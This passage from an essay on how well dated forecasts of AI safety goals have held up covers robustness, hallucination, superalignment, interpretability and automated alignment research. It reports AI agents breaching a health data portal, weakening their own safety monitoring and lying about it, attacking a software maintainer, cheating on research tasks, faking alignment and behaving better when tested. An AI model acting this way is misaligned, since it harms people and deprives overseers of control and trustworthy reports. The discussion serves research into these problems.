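Researchers have published thousands of dated predictions about when machines will play games, prove theorems, drive or translate, but only a handful about when people will make those machines reliable, understandable or aligned. Of the few safety goals whose predicted dates have passed, two, both about reliability, were met late or are still in dispute. The goal most clearly met early required only an explanation that sounded right.

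### Classifiers that small changes cannot fool

In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misidentify a photograph. Fixing this became one of the first AI safety problems with a proper benchmark.

The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. Each color value may change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. An ordinary network scores close to zero under these conditions. A 2018 network that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained to resist such changes scores about 44%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best network on the public leaderboard RobustBench scores 75.28%.

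People also make mistakes on the altered images, so progress should be measured against human accuracy rather than a perfect score. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) puts average human accuracy at about 90%, assuming that people would correctly classify every image that the best network did. By that standard, researchers have closed about two-thirds of the gap between 44% and human performance.

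The improvement has made networks less accurate on unaltered photographs. The leading robust network gets 93.6% of them right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Larger photographs are harder still. On ImageNet, the accuracy of one robust network in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) falls from 75% to 54% when the photographs are altered, even with only half as much change allowed. As the title indicates, resisting small changes also doesn't make a network sort objects the way people do.

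No one seems to have predicted in 2013 how long a solution would take, so the 13 years since then don't give an error ratio, but a narrower forecast does. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on the site Hypermind to predict scores on four benchmarks. They expected the best robust score on CIFAR-10 to reach 70.4% by the end of June 2022, but it reached only 66.6%. A network passed 70.4% in February 2023, about 18 months after the forecast instead of 10 or 11, which gives an error ratio of about 1.7.

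The same forecasters greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. They expected a score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. They had not expected a score that high until about 2025, so the error ratio is roughly 1/4. The contrast with robustness is suggestive because the same people made both forecasts at the same time. But robustness was the only safety benchmark of the four, and its score fell only a few points short of the forecast, within the range the forecasters had considered possible.

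A harder version of the goal puts no limit on how much someone may alter the image. On the Metaculus question *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?*, 77 forecasters gave a median date of August 2026, with half the probability between July 2024 and July 2029. The median was probably too early, because the best network on the leaderboard still fails on a quarter of photographs that are only slightly altered.

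### False statements by chatbots

Chatbots state falsehoods with confidence, which is usually called hallucination. This is a safety problem when people rely on the answers for medicine or law. In June 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he expected to get the problem to "a much, much better place" in a year and a half to two years, after which people would no longer talk about it. *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...* (O'Brien, 2023) contrasts this with the view of the linguist Emily Bender, who said the problem was not fixable because language models only produce plausible strings of words.

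That same month Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, replied, "Bet?" Gary Marcus had already offered to bet $25,000. Crovitz recounts in *AI gets accurate* that Marcus then complained that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" still let a model be wrong 20% of the time. Crovitz, whose company sells ratings of news sources to AI developers, made a milder forecast that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024.

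Models did improve. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its small models on short factual questions that its researchers had chosen for their difficulty. The older model, o4-mini, got 75% of them wrong, and the newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 26% wrong. The newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly, but it declined to answer about half of them, while the older one almost always gave an answer. By the end of 2025, a good model could probably meet Suleyman's 20% standard on everyday questions.

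People still talk about LLM hallucinations, though. In September 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte had to reissue a report for the Australian government to correct faulty citations and a wrong summary of a court case (Willison, 2025). Traders on the play-money site Manifold gave an 8% chance of a yes in *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* and a 40% chance in *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*

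Altman was right that the problem would get better, but people have not stopped discussing it. If his forecast is judged on that second point, its error ratio is at least 1.8 and growing. Suleyman's is at least 1.4 if "largely eliminated" means that errors are rare, and perhaps 1 or less by his own definition. Both men were selling chatbots, and their optimism fits the pattern among people who promote their own work. Bender's forecast has not been refuted, but a forecast of "never" cannot be confirmed. If models learn to decline to answer whenever they are unsure, her explanation of why they make errors may matter less than she expected.

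### OpenAI's four-year goal

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within four years. The company admitted that success was not guaranteed. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike would lead the team. Leike explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that they planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, make sure they could trust it, and then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

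OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured, spread over the four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received this allocation. It had to rely on a far smaller share of the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. According to Fortune (2024), Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI dissolved the team, merging its work into other research. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue the same kind of work.

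The four years end in July 2027, so the goal is still open. On the Metaculus question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, 218 people put the chance of such an announcement by the end of June 2027 at 1%. A solution from another laboratory would not count. Missing the goal would be weak evidence about how hard alignment is, because OpenAI withdrew the effort on which the date depended, much as the United States did with machine translation after 1966.

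### Following instructions and explaining moves

In 2020 the largest language models were good at continuing a text but poor at doing what a user asked. If someone typed a question, the model might add three more questions, as though completing a list. Researchers largely fixed this by training models on human feedback. People write examples of good answers. They then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network learns to predict which one a person would prefer. Developers train the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size that had not been.

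This was real progress on alignment because it made models do what users intend far more often, and ChatGPT followed within the year. But nobody seems to have published a predicted date for it, so it is hard to call it early. The closest substitute is a milestone from the surveys of AI researchers, which was giving good answers to questions that have no definite correct answer. According to Alexander, the 2016 panel expected this in 2026 and the 2022 panel in 2032, and it was one of the five milestones that ChatGPT met in 2022. The error ratios are about 0.6 and 1/40. However, meeting the milestone takes knowledge and fluency as well as willingness to follow instructions, so safety research deserves only part of the credit.

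Training on human approval also leads models to flatter users, since people sometimes prefer flattery to the truth. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because the updated model agreed with users too readily.

Another survey milestone was a machine being able to explain an AI's choice of moves in a computer game. This looks more like a safety goal, because it concerns whether people can understand what an AI system is doing. The 2016 panel predicted 2026, and the 2022 panel predicted 2031. Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT met the milestone in 2022, so the error ratios are about 0.6 and 1/36.

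However, the survey's wording required only that an explanation "feels concise and complete to a layman", not that it be true. Language models are very good at producing such explanations, which can be wrong even about the model's own thinking. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. AI therefore achieved plausible explanations early, but people who want to know whether a system is safe need accurate ones.

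### Do language models understand human values?

Older writing on AI risk often assumed that it would be very hard to tell a machine what people want. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from it, and the device blows up the building, throwing her out. Every attempt to fix the wish leaves out something else people care about. In 2019, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating whether anyone could get AI to understand human values, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. The most impressive systems at the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, like the program that taught itself Go, and nobody knew how to teach such a system what people care about.

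In October 2023 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that this difficulty had turned out to be smaller than expected. Earlier writers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of the Singularity Institute), had treated it as a major problem to specify a function that would tell good outcomes from bad ones roughly as a person does. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, could already do this for ordinary situations. If someone described the wish about the burning building, its answer would identify what was wrong with the explosion. People could also read and check its judgments. Barnett concluded that people who had counted this part of alignment as hard should become somewhat more optimistic, though he did not claim that alignment as a whole was solved.

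Yudkowsky and others at the institute replied that they had always expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to know what people want. The hard part, in their view, is making it act on that knowledge. Their colleague Rob Bensinger had made this point in a 2013 essay titled *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

Barnett had anticipated some of this. He was asking whether developers would have a usable description of human values before they built a superintelligence, not whether the superintelligence would understand people. Developers now have such a description and can use it in training. For example, Anthropic gives Claude a written constitution, and words such as "helpful" and "harmless" can guide a model only if it already understands them.

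The disagreement is now about whether models pick up motives along with knowledge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes they do. Transformer quotes him as writing that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from the human text developers first train them on. If so, the con artist is a misleading comparison, since models would start with a tendency to act on human values as well as knowledge of them. But humanlike motives include spite and ambition, and later training can strengthen some motives over others.

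Barnett is right about the narrower question of specifying ordinary human judgments. In 2007 this seemed to need its own research program, and language models later made it possible with almost no extra work. But no one had predicted when it would be solved, so how much people overestimated its difficulty is a matter of interpretation, and the two sides still disagree about what the earlier essays meant.

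### Interpretability by 2027

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's target was for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay he guessed that something like a dependable brain scan for AI was five to ten years away, and he worried that very powerful systems would arrive first.

AI researchers had been more doubtful. In the 2023 survey, only about 20% thought it more likely than not that users of leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. The two goals differ, since a developer could detect that something is wrong with a model without being able to give every user the reasons for each answer.

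Some of the field has since changed direction. Many researchers had been working on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into thousands of simpler patterns that people can label. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported that a much simpler method was better at spotting harmful requests, and the team then put less effort into sparse autoencoders. Later that year, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, described a broader move from trying to understand networks completely to partial methods that researchers can test on practical problems.

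It is unclear whether this change makes Amodei's target more or less likely. Detecting most problems may not require complete understanding, so the practical methods could reach the target sooner. But nobody has a list of all the problems a model might have, so it is hard to show that a method finds most of them. In 2027, Anthropic and its critics could reasonably disagree about whether detecting problems that Anthropic's own researchers had planted in test models counts as success.

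### How few predictions can be scored

The table collects the predictions about safety goals that have both a date and some recognizable standard of success.

| Goal | Forecast made | Forecaster | Predicted wait (years) | Reached | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust score of 70.4% on CIFAR-10 | August 2021 | Hypermind | 0.9 | February 2023 | 1.7 |
| People stop talking about hallucinations | June 2023 | Sam Altman | 2 at most | Not yet | At least 1.8 |
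| Hallucinations largely eliminated | June 2023 | Mustafa Suleyman | 2.5 at most | Disputed | 1 or less, or at least 1.4 |
| An AI's game moves explained | Mid-2016 | Survey | 10 | 2022 | 0.6 |
| An AI's game moves explained | Mid-2022 | Survey | 9 | 2022 | 0.03 |
| Core problems of superintelligence alignment solved | July 2023 | OpenAI | 4 | Not yet | Due July 2027 |
| Interpretability detects most model problems | April 2025 | Dario Amodei | 2.7 at most | Not yet | Due 2027 |

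The seven rows cover five separate goals, and the predicted dates have passed for only three of them: robustness, hallucination and explanation. Two of the three look late. If each goal were equally likely to be late or early, at least two of three would be late half the time, so the count is no evidence of bias in either direction. None of the three concerns a system deliberately working against its developers, the problem that alignment researchers worry about most.

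The shortage is partly due to outcomes being hard to measure. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list of questions that forecasters might work on, marks some as possibly unresolvable. It suggests commissioning a forecasting group to answer those anyway, or setting up a council to judge outcomes that public records can't settle. Another solution is to survey experts. In Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025), 25 forecasters expect about 30% of alignment experts to consider the techniques of 2029 sufficient, with half of the probability between 18% and 50%. That question will have a clear answer, but it will measure only the experts' opinions, which could be wrong in the same direction as everyone else's.

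### Have researchers met only the easy versions?

Some researchers have become more optimistic about AI safety, though they had no scored forecast to go on. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough to keep AI under human control. It also reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, who directs a research program at a British government agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. In effect, both men concluded that they had overestimated how hard alignment would be.

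Evan Hubinger, who leads the testing of alignment methods at Anthropic, disagreed with this inference in late 2025. He thinks current models are quite well aligned, but he argues that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problems. He gave three reasons why harder ones may follow.

The first reason is oversight. People can usually check what today's models do, because the models are not much more capable than the people checking. Once a model writes research that no human can follow, nobody will know whether to reward it. The second reason is that language models learn to imitate characters from human text. The bad characters have been easy to recognize, like the version of xAI's chatbot Grok that called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. A much more capable model might learn to imitate a character that hides its intentions. The third reason is training on long tasks.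 A model that has to run a business for a simulated year may earn more reward by gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. If it comes to value those things for themselves, it has an incentive to behave well during training so that its developers don't change its goals.

Hubinger gave each of these scenarios less than a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. He worries most about a misaligned model that helps build its successor and quietly aligns that successor with itself.

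Garriga-Alonso answers that researchers can fail many times and learn from it, as engineers do when a bridge falls. Each aligned model can help supervise the next, which is only slightly more capable, so the argument works like mathematical induction with today's models as the first case. Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope, but he expects each step between models to be larger and therefore harder than the last, because capability grows exponentially.

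Whether the steps are growing depends on the unit, just as the size of a forecasting error does. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially. The same models have improved at a roughly steady rate on rating scales like the one used for chess. Neither measure was designed to measure how hard it is for one model to supervise another, so existing data can't settle this part of the dispute.

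Leike is more hopeful than Hubinger, although they work at the same company and agree on most of the facts. He has long argued that judging work is easier than producing it, which would let people, with help from AI, supervise systems that outperform them. He also told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Yet he described current alignment work as "on easy mode", because the models are not really superhuman, and warned that the problem has not been solved, even if it can be.

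Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, takes a similar position. He says that basic methods for supervising stronger models have worked better than he expected, but that many things will start to fail once models are far beyond human ability. If Hubinger is right, the good behavior of current models is like the 1954 demonstration in New York, which used material that suited the machine. The comparison slightly understates the evidence from current models, since hundreds of millions of people use them for whatever they like, but no one has yet used a far more capable model.

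### Misbehavior in 2026

In 2026 AI agents misbehaved outside the laboratory often enough to test some of these views. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its own agents by mid-October. In June one of these agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government learned of the breach only in September and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor. In two other cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of the agents falsely denied having done so.

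The incident most relevant to Barnett's argument happened in July, when the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. Yet the institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), describes how the model often called such an attack harmful when researchers asked it separately. This is close to what Bensinger's title described, a system that knows what people would object to and does it anyway. The incident involved one model in one unusual setting, but it shows that a model can call an action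 harmful when asked and still take it.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. Their outputs also stated more often that the model was being tested, so the improvement may partly reflect the models behaving more cautiously when observed.

These cases don't test Hubinger's main claim, because people could see that the agents' behavior was wrong once they looked at it. All of the incidents therefore belong to the versions he calls easy. They pose more of a challenge to Garriga-Alonso's argument that engineers learn from each failure, as they do when a bridge falls. Engineers can learn this way only if people discover failures quickly and can tell what went wrong, but Australia didn't hear about the Medicare breach for three months, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why its agents had interfered with their own monitoring.

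## Should AI safety problems be expected to come late or early?

Few predictions about AI safety have reached their target dates, so people estimating how long alignment will take have to rely on other evidence. Some expect it to run late because hard problems usually take newcomers longer than they expect. Others expect it to come early because science often moves faster than people predict, especially now that AI does part of the research. The answer may also vary by safety problem, depending on whether anyone can test a solution.

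### Newcomers and veterans

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known case for expecting AI safety problems to come late in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Item 37 describes a common life cycle in which a bright young scientist takes on a problem that turns out to be very hard, ignores older colleagues' warnings, fails, and eventually becomes a cynical veteran who warns the next generation. He argues that a new field has no veterans, so nobody tempers the optimism. His example is the Dartmouth proposal, and he quotes its sentence about making a significant advance in one summer.

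Yudkowsky quotes the organizers accurately, but the quotation is a weak example because they gave no date for solving anything. Simon's forecast for chess or Dostert's for translation would have been a better example.

The life cycle fits people who promote their own work, so it is reasonable to expect safety goals to be met later than AI companies say.

It fits veterans less well, and some people, including Yudkowsky, have worked on alignment for more than twenty years. The computer scientists polled in 1972, who had already seen plenty of disappointment, now look only slightly too optimistic about human-level AI. Veterans can also be too pessimistic. At the start of 2024, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that simply scaling up a model's initial training on text would cause catastrophic misalignment at 5–10%. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, lowered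 this to 1–5% because much larger models had kept behaving like text predictors and had not developed goals of their own.

Yudkowsky advises people to adopt now the pessimism that they will predictably reach later. This is sound if the direction of the change is predictable. Someone who expects to conclude next year that a job will take forty years has no good reason to say ten today. But the larger sets of forecasts erred in both directions, and if good and bad surprises are equally likely and equally large, people can't predict whether they will become more pessimistic, so the advice gives them no reason to do so now.

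### A hard problem or a single attempt?

In item 37, Yudkowsky also claims, separately from his point about optimism, that the first serious failure may leave nobody alive to try again. He thinks most of the danger comes from this. He writes that nothing on his list is impossible in principle, and that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

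Yudkowsky compares the missing ideas to a change in the formula that each unit of a neural network applies to its input. For decades most researchers used a fairly complicated formula that made networks with many layers hard to train. Its replacement, which just turns negative numbers into zero, is much simpler but took decades to find and catch on. Alignment may have equally simple solutions, but Yudkowsky fears that developers will have to make their first critical attempt without them. He thinks people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a century and unlimited retries.

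We can't infer from past error ratios how likely a first attempt is to succeed, because people could retry nearly all of those goals. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch. Even the mathematics goals, which came very early, involved many failures, as the low success rates on Erdős problems show. If a method works one time in ten, twenty independent attempts will produce at least one success about 88% of the time. A goal can therefore be reached early even if any single attempt would probably fail.

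People disagree about whether alignment allows only one attempt. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because such models need enormous capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed very smoothly. Hubinger relies less on retries and wants training methods that developers can trust even when nobody can check the resulting model. He expects the best evidence for these methods to come from testing them beforehand on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned.

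Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems can teach people a lot, but he expects many problems to appear only in stronger ones. One problem he expected to appear at the level of superintelligence is a system that acts aligned in order to fool its developers. His rough rule is that if this problem is typical in how early it appears, about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after this one does. Hubinger reports that current models already act aligned to fool their developers, but clumsily enough for researchers to catch them. By Yudkowsky's rule, about half of the problems should therefore have appeared by now, well before superintelligence. That is better than he expected, although the clumsy version of a problem may not teach researchers much about the subtle one.

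### From the steam engine to P versus NP

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. It runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP in between. On it he sketched informal probability curves showing how hard different people expected alignment to be.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the same range through three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, success takes a substantial scientific and engineering effort, and in the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system far more capable than people. Anthropic warns that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If so, the good behavior of today's models is weak evidence about where alignment falls on Olah's scale.

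Hubinger thinks that if developers only have to train away bad behavior they can easily detect, alignment is no harder than building the steam engine, and he expects them to succeed. But he still considers it very possible that alignment is as hard as the Apollo program, and he doesn't think the evidence so far rules this out.

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, is less confident about the easy end of the difficulty range. In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026), he notes that Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 and that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot didn't include brakes, which steam pumps had never needed, and he allegedly drove into a wall. Dickens asks readers to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing that they will die if they get anything wrong.

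Dickens describes two ways in which an easy problem could still end in disaster. Methods that aligned the last model might fail on a superintelligence in a way that a little tinkering would fix, but the developers might lose control before they could tinker. Or a company might know how to align its system but skip the work because it feared a competitor. Even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to stronger systems, he puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at about 10%.

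One reader replied that the scale measures total effort, so its axis could roughly be relabeled in person-hours. On this reading, the steam engine mark shows how much work alignment needs but not whether people would survive their mistakes, so Dickens's warning can be correct without being an objection to the scale. Other readers thought that a problem people must solve on the first try belongs further up the scale by definition.

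Reading "difficulty" as effort is more useful for forecasting, because it keeps the amount of work separate from the number of chances to get it right. A difficulty prior then covers only the work. Someone who moves alignment from "steam engine" to "Apollo" because mistakes could be fatal, and then also lowers the odds of success for the lack of retries, has counted the same danger twice.

Another reader objected that Dickens had shown only that each new model might have a fatal new flaw, not that it was likely to. I think this is the main weakness of his argument, because his story about the brakes is equally consistent with a low or a high chance of such a flaw. If each step up in capability carries a 1% chance, ten steps carry a risk of about 10%. If the chance is 20% per step, the risk is about 89%.

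The upper half of the scale also assumes that people do the work. Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak, more than alignment research could hire. AI agents might supply that much labor, and they have already helped solve two of the Millennium Prize problems, which include P versus NP. If they can do the same for alignment, a problem could need an enormous amount of work and still take only a few years.

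### Will AI do the safety research?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has made the general case for expecting early solutions, arguing that people have often badly underestimated how fast scientific knowledge would grow and how well it could solve big problems. He names three people who would have called a goal especially hard just before it was met: Lord Kelvin on flight, Albert Einstein on nuclear energy and the biologist Paul Ehrlich on feeding the world.

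People remember these cases because the skeptics were wrong, so the cases don't show how often skeptics are wrong. But they support Ngo's more modest claim that nobody knows whether alignment is harder than building capable AI. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he added that machines had met several grand challenges, including chess, with far less general intelligence than people had thought necessary. If alignment research is similar, AI systems too limited to be dangerous might do much of it.

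Researchers have begun to test this. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weak model trains a stronger one, much as people might one day have to train AI that outperforms them. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it performs as well as it could. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude, sharing their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

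The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two tasks the agents had not worked on. But when the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic sells, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and had the strong model choose it, bypassing the teacher.

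A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. On deception they averaged 85%, while methods from six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. The comparison favors the agents because only they could test and revise their methods.

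Anthropic also had a weaker Claude model work on an early version of a stronger one. Within 60 hours, the weaker model had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its usual training. A monitoring model found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from the agents' work on the ten failures.

These results are a good reason to expect some safety problems to be solved early. In a technical report on the April experiment, Anthropic suggests that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But the researchers chose problems that a computer could score, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that people already know how to measure.

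Other parts of alignment research lack such a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that people's judgments about many of these tasks are systematically flawed. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes, but in alignment this might not happen in time, so most of the research could be wrong without anyone knowing. Adding thousands of agents would then produce more papers without bringing a solution closer.

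Hubinger supports handing as much research as possible to AI, but points out that people must first align the AIs that do it. A company in a race might also reach the hard problems too late for the AIs to solve them. Much of the hope still rests on this approach. Paul Christiano, who developed training on human feedback at OpenAI, thinks no single current method has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) says the hope is that AI systems will find the solution while they rapidly speed up AI research.

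### Tests that a model can recognize

If easy testing helped Go come early and the lack of it delayed self-driving, safety problems should also come early or late depending on how well people can test a solution.

| Safety problem | Test | Weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting slightly altered images | Accuracy on altered photographs | Covers only small changes |
| Avoiding deception and flattery | Public benchmarks and simulated conversations | The model may recognize the test |
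| Detecting hidden goals | Finding goals that researchers planted | Goals that arise by themselves may look different |
| Supervising AI that outperforms people | A weak model supervising a stronger one | People still know the right answers |
| Behaving well when it could seize control | None that is safe to run | |

A test that is easy to run does not guarantee early success, as the slow progress on image robustness shows. A test can also stop working as models improve, because they may recognize that they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it does not recognize a test, and never when it does. Researchers measure a rate of 2% if it recognizes none of the tests, but only 0.1% if it recognizes 95% of them. The model then appears twenty times safer, although its behavior in real use has not changed. Go does not have this problem, because a program that recognizes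 an official match still has to win it.

Similarly, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators had a cheap, agreed test, but for years its results were misleading. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

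An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that AI is close to this point. He thinks models have become so good at recognizing when people are watching that further experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave without human control. Hubinger also sees signs that models are getting better at spotting evaluations, but he suggests two ways around this. Developers can test models on records of real use, which are harder for them to distinguish from live use. They can also examine what happens inside the network, though this depends on further progress in interpretability. A more capable model may be better at pretending to be aligned during a test, but it is not obviously better at keeping signs of the pretense out of its internal activity.

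Where no trustworthy test exists, driving is the better comparison, and the answer depends on how safe AI needs to be. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in December 2025, according to Transformer, that companies need to make AI millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. A millionfold improvement takes about 20 doublings, or 20 years at one doubling a year, a rate slightly faster than Waymo's early progress. Yudkowsky would accept a much lower standard, a powerful system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks developers are not on course to reach even that.

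### Capabilities early and safety late

A forecaster who is wrong by the same factor about capabilities and safety will still get the order right. Suppose someone expects dangerous capabilities in 20 years and adequate safety methods in 10. If both arrive four times sooner, safety methods take 2.5 years and dangerous capabilities take 5. Safety still comes first, but the margin shrinks from 10 years to 2.5.

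The order can change if the errors differ. Let *C* and *S* be the predicted waits for capabilities and safety, and let *c* and *s* be their error ratios. Safety comes first only if

s / c < C / S

In this example, C/S is 2. If capabilities take a quarter of the predicted time and safety takes 1.7 times the predicted time, s/c is 6.8, and capabilities arrive after 5 years and safety after 17. The ratios of a quarter and 1.7 are roughly the Hypermind forecasters' errors for competition mathematics and image robustness, though one pair of benchmarks isn't enough to establish a rule.

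AI-assisted research could widen the difference. Suppose capabilities and safety each need ten more years of work at today's pace, and AI makes measurable work ten times faster but doesn't speed up the rest. If 90% of capabilities work is measurable but only half of safety work is, capabilities will take 1.9 years and safety will take 5.5.

Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, also estimates that capabilities research receives about 100 times as much investment as alignment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI says its agents now do three days' work for every day that its human researchers do. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that research itself must have sped up by far more than the doubling METR estimated for overall progress, because AI assistance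 does not directly supply more chips or data. The UK AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that such speedups could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards.

AI may also be able to help with alignment only for a short time before it becomes too capable to supervise. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But Go programs had taken decades to climb through the amateur levels, and self-driving cars still can't drive everywhere a person can, more than ten years after a good demonstration. We don't know which of these patterns AI research will follow.

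Faster science may not help as much as Ngo hopes. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work also speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities. For example, training on human feedback also helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Anthropic still counts it as safety research, because later safety methods built on it. Ngo doubts that anyone can separate alignment work from capabilities work cleanly enough to base policy on the distinction. One of his critics replied that alignment that arrives too early does no harm, but capabilities that arrive before alignment could be disastrous, so not knowing which is harder is a reason for caution.

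People worry most about capabilities arriving early and safety arriving late, because powerful systems would then exist for years before anyone knew how to make them reliable. The delay in safety would matter much less if capabilities were late too, since people could use the extra time, and capabilities could arrive early with less harm if safety kept up. Self-driving cars never caused a problem on that scale, because companies could keep a test driver in the car until the software was ready, and California could suspend Cruise's permits when its software wasn't ready.

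Developers could hold AI back in a similar way, which would delay capabilities rather than speed up safety. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown. Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the existential risk from misalignment depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. He has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could lower it to 7%.

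## How does the choice of pattern change a probability?

Suppose a team expects to solve an AI safety problem in 10 years, but the world needs the solution within 8, before dangerous systems arrive. Judging by past AI goals, the team's estimate could be badly wrong in either direction, and its chance of finishing in time depends on which direction is more likely. These numbers are illustrative, and readers can later replace the ratios with historical ones.

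If the problem resembles the goals that came late, call it a late problem, and let its error ratio (actual time divided by predicted time) be 2, 4 or 8 with equal chance. It then takes 20, 40 or 80 years. If it resembles the goals that came early, call it an early problem, with a ratio of 1/4, 1/2 or 1, so that it takes 2.5, 5 or 10 years. Let *w* be the probability that the problem is late. No late problem meets the 8-year deadline, and an early one does in two cases out of three, so the chance of success in time is

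(1 − w) × 2/3

This comes to 53% if *w* is 0.2, 33% if it is 0.5, and 13% if it is 0.8. Two people who agree on all six possible waits can therefore still differ by a factor of four in their estimates of the chance of success.

### What a typical ratio hides

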